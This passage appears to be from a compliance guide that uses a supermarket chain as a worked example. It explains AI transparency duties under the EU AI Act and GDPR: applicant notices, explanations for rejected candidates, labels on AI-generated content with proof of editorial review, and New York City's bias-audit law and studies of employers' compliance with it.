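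The chain's recruitment agent, which emails applicants, must disclose that it is AI and that it acts for the chain. A label at the top of the email can do this. The email needs no label if a person has properly reviewed it and sends it as the applicant's main contact. A recruiter who releases 50 rejection emails with one click would hardly meet that condition.

### What "clear and distinguishable" means

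Article 50(5) requires notices under Article 50, including labels on deep fakes and certain texts, to be clear and distinguishable. The Commission considers a notice clear if people can notice, understand and access it, and distinguishable if they can easily tell it apart from other information and its surroundings. A notice in the terms of use, a manual or a page hidden under several menus fails because people often don't read these.

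The guidelines list other techniques that are not enough on their own:

| Technique | Problem |
|---|---|
| "Services on this website use AI" | Does not identify the service |
| "Your assistant will help you" | Does not reveal that the assistant is AI |
| "This system uses LLMs" | Names a technology without explaining what it means for the user |
| An invisible watermark | People cannot perceive it |
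| A tone at the start of a call | Can only support a spoken notice |

These guidelines are not binding and interpret Article 50, not Article 26. But the Commission says that deployers can combine the notices under Articles 26(11) and 50, and that the combined notice would then have to meet the stricter standard. It makes sense to apply that standard to the ranking notice anyway.

Deployers have to check whether other EU accessibility laws apply, such as the directives on public-sector websites and on products and services, because Article 50 adds no accessibility requirements of its own. If children are likely to see the notice, it must also suit their age.

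### A notice for the ranking tool

The chain puts this text in a separate box directly above the button that submits an application:

> **We use AI to help assess applications.** Software compares your CV with the job advertisement, gives it a score and ranks it among the other applications. A recruiter reads your application before seeing the score and decides whether to invite you. You can ask our recruitment team to explain how the software affected our decision. Their phone number and email address are below.

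The heading and the first sentence meet the requirement of Article 26(11). The box, its position and the plain wording should make the notice clear and distinguishable, provided it also works on a phone and with a screen reader. The notice does not replace the information the GDPR requires, such as how long the chain keeps the data, so the chain links to that separately. The chatbot needs its own notice because people can use it without opening the application form.

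The sentence about the recruiter goes further than Article 26(11) requires. It is useful to applicants, but the chain should include it only if it has review records to prove it. If the chain later lets recruiters see the scores first, it must change the notice the same day.

By contrast, the sentence "By applying, you accept our terms, which describe our use of innovative technologies" would fail because it doesn't mention AI or ranking and sends applicants to a document that few will read.

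### Proving that applicants received the notice

For applicant A-7Q4M, the chain keeps four records as proof of the notice:

| Record | Example | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Dated wording | Notice 4, version 3, in use from 1 February 2028 | What the notice said when she applied |
| Screenshots | Six images: three languages, each on a phone and a computer | What the notice looked like and where it stood |
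| Delivery record | A-7Q4M; version 3; phone; displayed 12 March 2028, 19:20; application submitted 19:46 | That the site displayed the notice before she applied |
| Accessibility check | 30 January 2028: keyboard, screen reader and enlarged text, with faults and repairs | Whether people with disabilities could read it |

Each of these records shows something that another one misses. A screenshot shows the page on the chain's test phone, not on the applicant's. An ordinary server log shows that the site sent the page, but not that the box loaded. The chain therefore activates the submit button only after the applicant's browser reports that the box has loaded, and saves that report under the applicant's code.

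The chain did not add a box for applicants to tick. A tick shows only that someone clicked the box, and it could mislead applicants into thinking the chain is asking for their consent.

The chain should also compare the number of delivery records with the number of applications. If it has 12,000 applications but 11,100 delivery records, 900 people may have received no notice. Perhaps 700 of them applied by email and 200 through an outside job portal. The chain can send the email applicants an automatic reply containing the notice and rank them only after the mail server has delivered it. For the portal applicants, it needs the portal to display the notice and supply delivery records.

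Angene (2026), in *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*, points out that applicants who saw no notice can complain and that the AI Office has launched tools for reporting suspected breaches. A dated screenshot of the notice may settle a complaint about its wording, but only the delivery record can show whether a particular applicant received it.

### Whether people notice and understand such notices

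People seem to remember a notice if it is prominent enough. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw a card with the EU's label for AI-generated content before the conversation and a banner throughout, and 97.8% of them recalled the label. But 29.5% of the group without a label also remembered seeing one. So if 30% of the chain's applicants said in a survey that they had seen its notice, it could be that almost none of them had.

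The label had no meaningful effect on persuasion. The chatbot shifted opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without the label and by 13.1 points with it. At least 98% of each group knew that they had talked to an AI chatbot, so they learned little from the label. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. Their opinions shifted by only 6.3 points.

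Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found less encouraging results for detailed notices in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. In their experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. The banner "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong slightly reduced their trust in it, but did not reliably make them less convinced they were right or more willing to repair the relationship.

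Neither experiment involved job applications, and both displayed their notices throughout the conversation. An applicant who wants to submit a form on a phone may pay less attention. Android permission prompts also appear just before people do what they came to do, and *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications* (2026) cites earlier research showing that these prompts got little attention and that many users understood them poorly.

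People may also be unable to tell when a notice is wrong. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) found no evidence that participants could reliably tell AI-generated faces from human-made ones without a label, so they might not have noticed a false label. Similarly, applicants cannot see whether a recruiter read their CV before looking at the score.

A delivery record proves only that the notice was displayed, which may be all that Article 26(11) requires. To find out whether people notice and understand the text, the chain can ask 200 volunteers to fill in a made-up application, half with the notice on the form and half without it. The test uses volunteers because the chain should not withhold the notice from real applicants. If 70 people in the first group and 30 in the second say they saw a notice about AI, the difference is 40 percentage points,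 with a 95% confidence interval of about 27 to 53.

The chain also asks the first group what the software does and who decides. If only 52 of the 100 know that software ranks their application, the chain should rewrite the notice and test it again. Together with the delivery records, the result gives an inspector reason to believe that the notice was both delivered and easy to understand.

### The right to an explanation

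A notice gives all applicants the same information, but a rejected applicant may want to know what happened in her own case. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives her a right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation. The right does not cover systems used in critical infrastructure, EU or national law can restrict it, and it applies only where no other EU law already provides it. The article sets no deadline for the explanation.

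It is unclear when the right to an explanation takes effect. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains the postponed high-risk rules, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the original date, 2 August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that date still holds for provisions the Omnibus did not postpone. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk start in December 2027, according to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. The chain would be wise to answer requests now, because the GDPR may require an explanation anyway.

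How much detail an explanation must give is also unsettled. According to Covington's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision-making* (2025), a Bulgarian court has asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether consumers can demand the algorithm itself under Article 86, and whether judges can order a company to hand over source code. In May 2026, Smith wrote in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* that neither this case nor a second one could succeed on the basis of Article 86, at least for now.

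Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a similar right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision is based solely on automated processing. The main judgment on this right is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile operator had refused a customer a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally, but the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

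The CJEU requires the company to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had instead wanted the company to disclose the formula, the value assigned to each factor and a list of other scores from the surrounding twelve months. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not give the customer the understanding the CJEU requires, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. The company must give an explanation even if the system is complex.

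Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company must give the information it considers protected to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law cannot impose a general ban on access to trade secrets. The same procedure applies to other people's data. The chain may therefore withhold from applicant A-7Q4M the scores of the other 159 applicants for the store manager's job, but it must be able to show those scores to a court. Its contract should require the vendor to supply secret details for this purpose.

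The applicant can rely on the GDPR right only if the recruiters' review was not meaningful, and she and the chain may disagree about whether it was. If it was, she would normally rely on Article 86. The chain cannot be sure which view a court will take, so it writes one explanation that meets both standards.

### An explanation for one rejected applicant

Suppose applicant A-7Q4M asks for an explanation a few days after her rejection. The reply "Your score was too low" would tell her neither how the chain used the score nor what she lacked. The chain writes this instead:

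> You applied to us for a job as a store manager. On 28 April 2028, we decided not to invite you to an interview because the job requires experience of managing a budget and you answered "no" to our question about this. A recruiter reached this view after reading your CV and application form, before she saw any result from our software. The software had compared your CV with the job advertisement, given you a score of 71, ranked you 38th of 160 applicants, and noted a two-year gap in your employment. The recruiter then confirmed her decision and disregarded the gap. If your answer about budgets was a mistake, you can tell us by 31 May and a different recruiter will look at your application again. You can also complain to the market surveillance authority or the data protection authority.

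The letter explains the software's role and the main reason for the decision, which covers both parts of Article 86. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations should also enable people to challenge a decision. The letter does this by naming the answer that the applicant can correct.

The explanation only partly meets the CJEU's standard, because the applicant learns that the software used her CV but not what lowered her score. If the vendor has preserved the software version that ranked her, the chain can test the effect of her career break by scoring her CV with and without it. Because identical runs can differ by four points, the chain scores each version of the CV 20 times and compares the averages. If they are 71 with the break and 77 without it, the chain should add to the explanation that her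 score would have been about six points higher without the break, enough for the "high fit" label.

That sentence could help her in a discrimination claim, so the chain may be tempted to leave it out. Without it, the letter would mention the gap but not that it took six points off her score, and she might reasonably conclude that the software had not counted the gap either.

If 2% of 11,800 rejected applicants asked for such a reply and each reply took 30 minutes, the chain would spend 118 hours a year on them. A template can supply the general description of the software, but the reasons have to come from the review record and the log entry. The chain files a copy of the letter with review record RR-2431. If the chain later gave a court a different reason for the rejection, the applicant's lawyer could use the letter against it.

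## Labels on AI-generated content and proof of editorial review

The supermarket chain also uses AI to make advertisements and draft public reports. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the AI Act has required deployers to label deep fakes and any AI-generated text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A publisher that omits the label may therefore have to prove that the review took place.

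### Which content needs a label

A **deep fake** is an AI-generated or manipulated image, recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist. An image of an invented customer in an invented shop can therefore count, even if the deployer did not mean to deceive anyone.

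Text counts as published if a fairly large, open-ended group of people can read it. Matters of public interest include politics, public health, the environment and consumer safety. The table applies the Commission's explanations and examples to the chain:

| AI-generated content | Label needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a realistic avatar of the chief executive congratulating staff | Yes | It resembles a real person |
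| Image that makes strawberries look better than those on sale | Yes | It can mislead customers about the product |
| Real product in front of an AI-generated background | No, if the product looks as it really does | The background alone does not mislead |
| Mice arguing about cheese | No | Nobody would think it was real |
| Product description without health, safety or sustainability claims | No | It does not inform the public on a matter of public interest |
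| Food recall notice | Yes, unless a person has reviewed it | It concerns consumer safety |

A less prominent disclosure is enough for deep fakes in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works. An advertisement may count as such a work, but not if it simply shows a realistic artificial influencer demonstrating a product.

If the chain commissions an advertisement and leaves the agency to decide whether and how to use AI, the agency is the deployer and has to label the result. The chain should keep the brief and the contract, because they show who made that decision. It should also keep the creation dates of older images and videos, because deep fakes made before 2 August 2026 need no label. Text written before that date still needs one if the chain publishes it later without review.

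### What counts as human review

The exception for text applies only if someone has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and if a person or organisation holds the ultimate legal responsibility for publishing it. The exception does not cover deep fakes. If an editor approves an article illustrated with a realistic AI-generated photograph of a flood, the photograph still needs a label even if the article does not.

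According to the European Commission, human review is a deliberate examination of the text's substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The reviewer must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor actually exercises the power to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. The Commission does not accept any of the following as sufficient:

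- corrections of spelling and grammar
- the mere existence of an editorial policy
- a review by another AI system
- approval by an editor who has not engaged with the substance

A substantive AI edit after sign-off ends the exception, even if the earlier review was thorough. Using AI to correct a comma should not have this effect, but a publisher can avoid disputes over which edits are substantive by making human approval the last step before publication.

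### The Code's rules for deployers

Independent experts, in working groups chaired by Kalina Bontcheva and Anja Bechmann, drafted the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which appeared on 10 June. Signing it is voluntary. The second of its two sections is for deployers. Deployers that sign must carry out the measures worded with "will", while those worded with "encouraged" or "may" remain optional.

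| Medium | Label | Placement |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Icon or label with the capital letters "AI" | Where nothing covers it, such as the top right corner |
| Video | The same | At the start, after interruptions and, where possible, at regular intervals |
| Audio | Short spoken disclaimer | At the start, with reminders where appropriate |
| Text | Icon or label with the capital letters "AI" | For example, near the headline; it may cover only the AI-generated part |

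People must be able to notice the label without clicking on anything, so the provider's machine-readable mark is not a substitute. Deployers can use free EU icons with the word "generated" or "modified", or a basic icon with only "AI". The added words made the icons clearer in user tests.

The human rights organisation WITNESS criticised an earlier version of the Code for requiring deployers to distinguish generated from modified content without defining either category. WITNESS's *Input to the Second Draft of the Code of Practice* (2026) warned that platforms could label the same content differently. The final Code only encourages deployers to make this distinction, so two publishers may still label the same edited photograph differently.

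Signatories must also document how they label content. They may include real examples, which the first draft, from December 2025, would have required. The chain should include them anyway, because they can show problems that a written rule would not. If the rule puts the label in the top right corner, for example, a screenshot would show that the chain's phone app crops that corner. Deployers that regularly publish deep fakes or unreviewed text on matters of public interest also need a process for checking that the labels are correct.

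The first draft would have required a confidential channel for reporting missing labels. The final version only encourages one, but signatories must examine substantiated reports and correct mistakes without undue delay. Suppose a customer reports an unlabelled video to the chain. The chain saves a screenshot, finds that a phone template cut off the label, replaces the video the same day and checks the other 40 videos made with that template. It records the date and result of each step. If it corrected only the reported video, its records would look complete even though the other 40 videos might also lack labels.

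### How the approval date disappeared

The drafters removed most of the evidence that would have linked a review to a particular text:

| Item for deployers relying on the exception | First draft, December 2025 | Second draft, March 2026 | Final Code, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility | Required | Required | Required in the review policy |
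| Overview of review measures and staff | Required | Required | Required in the review policy |
| Documentation showing that texts had been reviewed | Required | Required | Not required for individual texts |
| Date of review and approval | Required | Not listed | Not required |
| Reference to the approved version | Required | Not listed | Not required |

The first draft required deployers to identify who held editorial responsibility, but not who reviewed the text, so they could name an editor-in-chief who had never seen it. The second draft, which the European Commission published, still required "minimal documentation" that the texts had undergone review or editorial control. The final Code states that the overview of review measures does not require documenting individual reviews.

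Media service providers, such as newspapers and broadcasters, can apply their existing procedures instead of writing a new policy if they are already subject to editorial standards and media regulation or self-regulation.

Journalists' unions had objected to the original list. *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act* (2026), by the Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists, argues that making such records a condition of the exception would allow indirect government oversight of editorial decisions. Press law and professional ethics already hold editors responsible, whatever tools they use. The unions wanted the law to presume that media with this legal responsibility exercise editorial control.

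Their concern is reasonable where an authority could demand a newspaper's notes on a sensitive investigation. But a date and a file name reveal little about sources or editorial choices. The argument also depends on the special position of the press, so it fails to explain why the final Code does not require a supermarket chain or an advertising agency to record individual reviews.

The case for such records is that the exception removes the label, so readers cannot tell that AI wrote the text and have no reason to ask who checked it. WITNESS wanted stronger compliance mechanisms for deployers and public access to compliance data, but did not specifically discuss the editorial exception. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) recommends that reporters keep notes or logs of their AI use, which would also help them write more informative disclosures.

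Keeping a basic record of editorial review takes little time, which weakens the objection that it costs too much. If a news site published 200 AI-assisted articles a day and an editor spent 15 seconds recording the date and version of each, this would take 50 minutes a day. It would take almost no time if the publishing software saved both automatically. Recording which facts the editor checked takes longer, but neither draft required that.

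### Proving the review of one disputed article

Suppose a local news site that has signed the Code publishes an AI-drafted article without a label. The article reports that the town council has voted to close the swimming pool, but the council voted to close it only for six weeks of repairs. A reader complains that nobody checked the article.

The site can show its review policy and name the company with editorial responsibility. That may satisfy the Code, but Article 50(4) requires that someone actually reviewed or controlled this text, and the Commission's guidelines reject a policy alone as proof. The site chose to rely on the exception, so an authority would probably expect it to show that both conditions were met. It could look for the following evidence:

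| Record | What it can show | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| History in the publishing software | Which account approved which version, and when | The editor may not have read it |
| Saved AI draft, compared with the published article | What the editor changed | A good draft may need no changes |
| Editor's note: "vote checked against minutes, item 7" | Which fact she checked, and how | She may have misread the minutes |
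| Editor's statement after the complaint | What she remembers | She has a reason to remember a careful review |

As with recruiters, a very short review time is stronger evidence that the editor didn't review the text than a long one is that she did. If the AI produced 620 words at 9:14:00 and the editor approved them at 9:14:40, she could hardly have read them, because at 240 words a minute reading alone takes more than two and a half minutes.

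Even careful reviewers miss errors, so the mistake does not prove that nobody reviewed the article. The note about item 7 would support the editor's account and show where she went wrong.

The site needs to save the AI draft before anyone edits it. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) points out that a journalist's editing of an AI-generated fact-check destroys the chain of provenance that machine-readable marks depend on. Nobody can then cleanly separate the AI's words from the journalist's by examining the published text.

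A short record for each article would be enough for most disputes. It would list the approving account, the time, the version and a line on the facts checked. To protect a source, the editor can write "confirmed by a second person" without naming anyone. The Code allows signatories to record additional information on the nature of the review, so the site can keep this record voluntarily.

### An AI-drafted sustainability report

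The supermarket chain, a listed company, uses AI to draft its sustainability report for 2026. The Commission's guidelines cover almost the same case: a listed company may publish an AI-generated sustainability report without a label if professionals in relevant functions, such as compliance, have reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

The chain publishes only one such report a year, so it can easily keep a full review record:

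| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| AI draft | Version 1, 3 March 2027, with the name and version of the tool |
| Reviewers | Head of sustainability, financial controller, compliance officer |
| Fact-check | All 64 figures compared with their sources; five corrected |
| Other changes | Two claims about suppliers removed for lack of evidence |
| Approval | Version 7, 22 March 2027, 16:10, with its digital fingerprint |
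| Editorial responsibility | The company; contact details in the website's legal notice |
| Publication | 24 March 2027, with the fingerprint of the published file |

At six minutes per figure, the fact-check takes about six and a half hours. The five corrections are good evidence that the reviewers examined the substance.

On 23 March, the communications team asks an AI tool to shorten the summary. The approved version says that food waste in the chain's stores fell by 18%, from 7,000 to 5,740 tonnes. The tool shortens this to "we cut our food waste by 18%". Waste in the warehouses rose from 3,000 to 3,660 tonnes, so the chain's total fell by only 6%, from 10,000 to 9,400 tonnes.

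The AI changed the meaning after sign-off, so the exception no longer applies. The two fingerprints would differ, and the chain should compare them before publishing the file. The chain can restore the approved sentence, have the reviewers check and approve the new summary, or label the summary as AI-modified. A label would satisfy Article 50(4) but leave the misleading claim in place, so the chain should correct the sentence anyway.

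If the chain has AI translate the approved report into English, somebody who can judge both the language and the subject also has to review the translation. Otherwise, the English version needs a label even though the original does not. The exception does not cover pictures. A realistic AI-generated photograph of a supplier's farm would probably need its own label, even if the compliance officer reviewed the text carefully.

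### Signatories and non-signatories

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the Member States, have assessed the Code as adequate. Deployers that sign it can therefore use it to demonstrate compliance, but both must meet the same legal duties:

| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| What authorities mainly check | Whether it has carried out the Code's measures | Whether its own measures satisfy Article 50 |
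| Explanation expected | How it applies the Code | Why its own measures are sufficient |
| Comparison with the Code | Not expected | Gap analysis |
| Requests for information | Probably fewer | Probably more, and more detailed |
| If it breaches Article 50 | Authorities may reduce a fine because it applied the Code | No such reduction for following the Code as a signatory |

A **gap analysis** compares the deployer's own measures with those in the Code. The Commission's guidelines say that non-signatories should carry one out. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* is less definite and says only that they "may have to". The safer course is to prepare one before an authority asks. If the chain had not signed, part of its analysis might look like this:

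| Measure in the Code | What the chain does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Label visible without any action | The app shows it only after a tap | Gap: move the label onto the image |
| Video label repeated after interruptions | Label only in the first five seconds | Gap: add it after each break |
| Process for checking labels | The agency checks its own work | Gap: the chain checks 30 items a month |
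| Channel for reporting missing labels | General customer service address | No gap, because the channel is optional |
| Public contact for editorial responsibility | Name only in an internal policy | Gap: add contact details to the legal notice |

A deployer that has not signed the Code can use another method if it explains why the method works, so departing from the Code does not necessarily breach the Act. For example, the chain could test whether 100 customers notice its own label as often as the EU icon.

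Deployers that sign the Code cannot choose individual commitments from their section, and those that opt out of part of it lose the corresponding benefit. The Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. If the local news site had a perfect review policy but its editor never looked at the swimming pool article, the site would still have breached Article 50(4).

### Labelling since August 2026

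Deployers had little time to prepare. Reed Smith notes that the Commission published its final guidelines on 20 July, less than a fortnight before the duties began to apply. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) reported on 19 August that the advertising industry was still working out when and how to label its content.

By 18 November, 219 organisations had signed the deployer section, according to the European Commission. They include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania, several Lithuanian and Greek news sites, and many advertising agencies. The number of independent organisations is slightly lower, because seven McCann offices and seven Universal Media offices are listed separately. Signatories promise to follow the Code, but readers cannot tell from the list how many advertisements or articles carry correct labels.

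No authority appears to have announced a fine or order under Article 50(4) by early December. This is weak evidence that deployers are complying, because the duty began only four months earlier and especially because a missing label is hard to notice when the content looks real.

The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI transparency in European news media* (2026) describes a study of how newsrooms interpret the new rule, what they tell their audiences and which editorial safeguards they say they use. The study's first report is dated November 2026. Such a study can show how newsrooms' policies differ, but researchers would also need to examine the reviews of individual articles to find out whether editors follow those policies.

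Newsrooms with the same approval rule can apply different standards of checking. *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026) examined four Norwegian newsrooms during the 2025 parliamentary election. All four had trained their staff extensively and required a person to approve AI-generated content before publication, with any exceptions clearly marked. Managers at two of them, Dagbladet and VG, said their organisations had to become more tolerant of errors caused by generative AI, but a manager at TV2 did not accept two or three errors in every story.

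A correct label may not protect the audience either. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) summarises studies in which AI labels made people more sceptical of articles and less willing to share them. But in another experiment, people still relied on information from a deepfake video after learning that it was fake.

Researchers cannot measure compliance with the text rule by counting missing labels alone. The audit of American newspapers covered about 250,000 articles, and its detection method flagged roughly 9% of recent ones as partly or entirely AI-generated, few of which disclosed it. Under Article 50(4), that omission would be lawful wherever an editor had properly reviewed the article and someone held editorial responsibility. If a detector flagged 90 of a European newspaper's 1,000 articles and five of them had labels, any number of the other 85, from none to all, could be lawful. Even with a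 perfect detector, an authority would have to ask for evidence of each review, and the Code does not require the newspaper to keep that evidence.

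## Published bias audits and public registers

New York City's bias audits and governments' registers of algorithms are public from the start, so researchers and state auditors have been able to check them. Editors' and recruiters' review notes, by contrast, normally stay inside the organisation until an authority or a court asks for them.

### What New York City employers must publish

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from screening applicants or candidates for promotion with an "automated employment decision tool" unless the tool has had a **bias audit** within the past year. The auditor must be independent, which rules out anyone who helped to develop the tool or has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

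The employer must also publish a summary of the audit before it uses the tool. According to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the summary goes on the employment section of the employer's website and stays there for at least six months after the last use. It must contain:

- the date of the audit and the date the employer began using the tool
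- the source of the data and an explanation of them
- the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate and the impact ratio for each group
- the number of people whose sex or race is unknown

The employer must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

The same department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of questions and answers for employers, explains that the law requires no specific action when an audit seems to show discrimination. Other laws against discrimination still apply, so an employer that publishes a bad result and keeps using the tool may give rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit.

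### Calculating an impact ratio

The **impact ratio** compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group.

Suppose the supermarket chain opens an office in New York, and its ranking tool assesses 1,200 applicants there in a year. "Selected" means the tool labelled the applicant "high fit".

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
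|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 150 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 400 | 108 | 27% | 0.90 |
| Sex unknown | 300 | Not included | – | – |

The ratio for women is 0.27 ÷ 0.30, or 0.90. US federal agencies have generally regarded a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal definition of discrimination, and Local Law 144 sets no threshold.

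The auditor repeats the calculation for seven racial and ethnic categories and for each combination of race and sex. The combinations can reveal disparities that don't appear in the separate categories. In the city's sample audit, the ratio for women is 0.98 and the lowest ratio for any racial group is 0.84, but the tool selected only seven of 17 Native American women, a ratio of 0.79.

That is the only ratio below 0.8 in the sample, and an auditor could lawfully leave it out. The rule allows auditors to omit ratios for groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and this group is 17 of 2,571 people, or 0.7%. The exemption is sensible because one more selected woman would raise the ratio to 0.90. The summary must still give the number of applicants and the selection rate for an omitted group, so a reader could calculate the ratio.

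For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. Employers rarely use the median as their cut-off, so the audit can miss a difference between groups at the cut-off they do use. For example, half of the men and half of the women might score above the median, a ratio of 1.00, while 20% of the men but only 12% of the women reach the 75 points needed for the "high fit" label, a ratio of 0.60.

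### The employer decides whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rule, this means that the employer does one of three things with the score or ranking:

- relies on it alone
- gives it more weight than any other criterion
- uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's decision

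The chain's recruiters read each application before they see the score, so the chain could argue that the law does not apply to it. A competitor that uses the same software to reject everyone below 60 points would need an audit. An applicant cannot tell the two employers apart because the difference is in how their recruiters work.

The chain's argument could also be wrong. If a seeded test showed that its recruiters often withdrew an invitation after seeing a low score, the score would in effect be overruling the recruiters' conclusions. An employer that considers itself exempt should therefore keep its review records and test results, even though the law does not require them.

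New York City applies the law only to tools used on people who have applied for a specific position or are up for promotion. Other tools are exempt, however much they influence a decision. The chain's candidate-search tool would therefore need no audit in New York, although the European Commission's draft guidelines treat it as high-risk.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

A few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues tested whether job seekers could find the audits (*Null Compliance*, 2024). Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 trained Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers checked the students' findings, and Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed.

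| Employers | Number | Audits found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

It would be easy to conclude that 95% of employers broke the law, but the study does not support this. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing document and call the resulting uncertainty "null compliance". The last column of this table applies the city's rules to each reason:

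| Why nothing was found | Would it be a breach? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that its tool is not covered | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses a covered tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if it uses a covered tool |
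| It sends notices by email or post | No, but it must still publish the audit |
| It published the documents somewhere obscure | Possibly, because they must be clear and conspicuous |

Nobody knows how many of the 267 employers used covered tools, so the 14 audits don't establish a compliance rate. The rate would be about 88% if 16 employers used such tools, but about 9% if 160 did. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and outsiders could not check this.

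The sample consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so shops and warehouses may differ. The students also submitted no applications, so they could not see notices that applicants receive only after applying. Even so, they clicked through 19 pages on average before they gave up looking for an audit, and an ordinary applicant would probably have stopped much earlier.

There are signs that employers withhold unfavourable results. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors reported clients who had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer removed an audit with two low ratios from its website before the search began, though it may have stopped using the tool. Of the 386 ratios in the audits that remained public, only nine (2.3%) were below 0.8, so the paper's figure of 96% above the threshold is slightly too low.

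### What 116 published audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined the quality of the audits. The group, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and three universities, collected every audit it could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. After hundreds of hours of searching, it had found 116 audits in 44 reports, published by 31 organisations.

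In this larger collection, 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The 2.3% in the earlier study is a share of individual ratios, not of audits, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations. If 2.3% of ratios were below 0.8 and they occurred independently, about 42% of audits would contain at least one.

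Missing data are a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several audits it was unknown for well over half of the applicants. The city does not allow auditors to infer it, for example from names.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing applicants could change a result. If a tool selected *s* of *n* known members of a group, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate must lie between

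*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*).

For the women in the chain's example, *s* is 108, *n* is 400 and *x* is 300, so their selection rate could be anywhere from 15% to 58%. If the men's rate stays at 30%, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.94, compared with the published 0.90.

These limits assume that all 300 unknown applicants are women, which is unlikely. If the share of women were the same among unknown applicants as among known ones, the lowest possible ratio would be 0.68. Across the published audits, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 under the first assumption and 28% under the second. The chain could narrow the range by asking applicants to volunteer their sex and race on a form that recruiters cannot see.

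Some audits showed little about how the tool treated real applicants. An employer without enough data of its own may use test data, for which the city has set no requirements, and 16% of the reports were based on it. At least one auditor generated the applicants' scores at random. Random scores favour no group, so in a large enough sample such an audit will produce ratios close to 1 however biased the tool is.

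Even real data may come from other employers, because employers may share an audit that pools their results if each has contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. Reports published by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to contain results from the same analyses of tools from the vendor HireVue. The law may well allow this, but a reader of JetBlue's report cannot tell how many of JetBlue's own applicants the figures include.

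Other gaps were simpler:

| Item | Share of audits |
|---|---|
| Date of first use not identifiable, although the law requires it | 86% |
| Job or position not identifiable | 62% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1, although the highest possible value is 1 | 54% |

The last figure means that the auditor had not compared every group with the group that had the highest selection rate. The researchers also found a 2024 update for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers had replaced the old report at the same web address, so the two versions could be compared only because the researchers had kept copies.

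### The city's review of 32 companies

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential problems.

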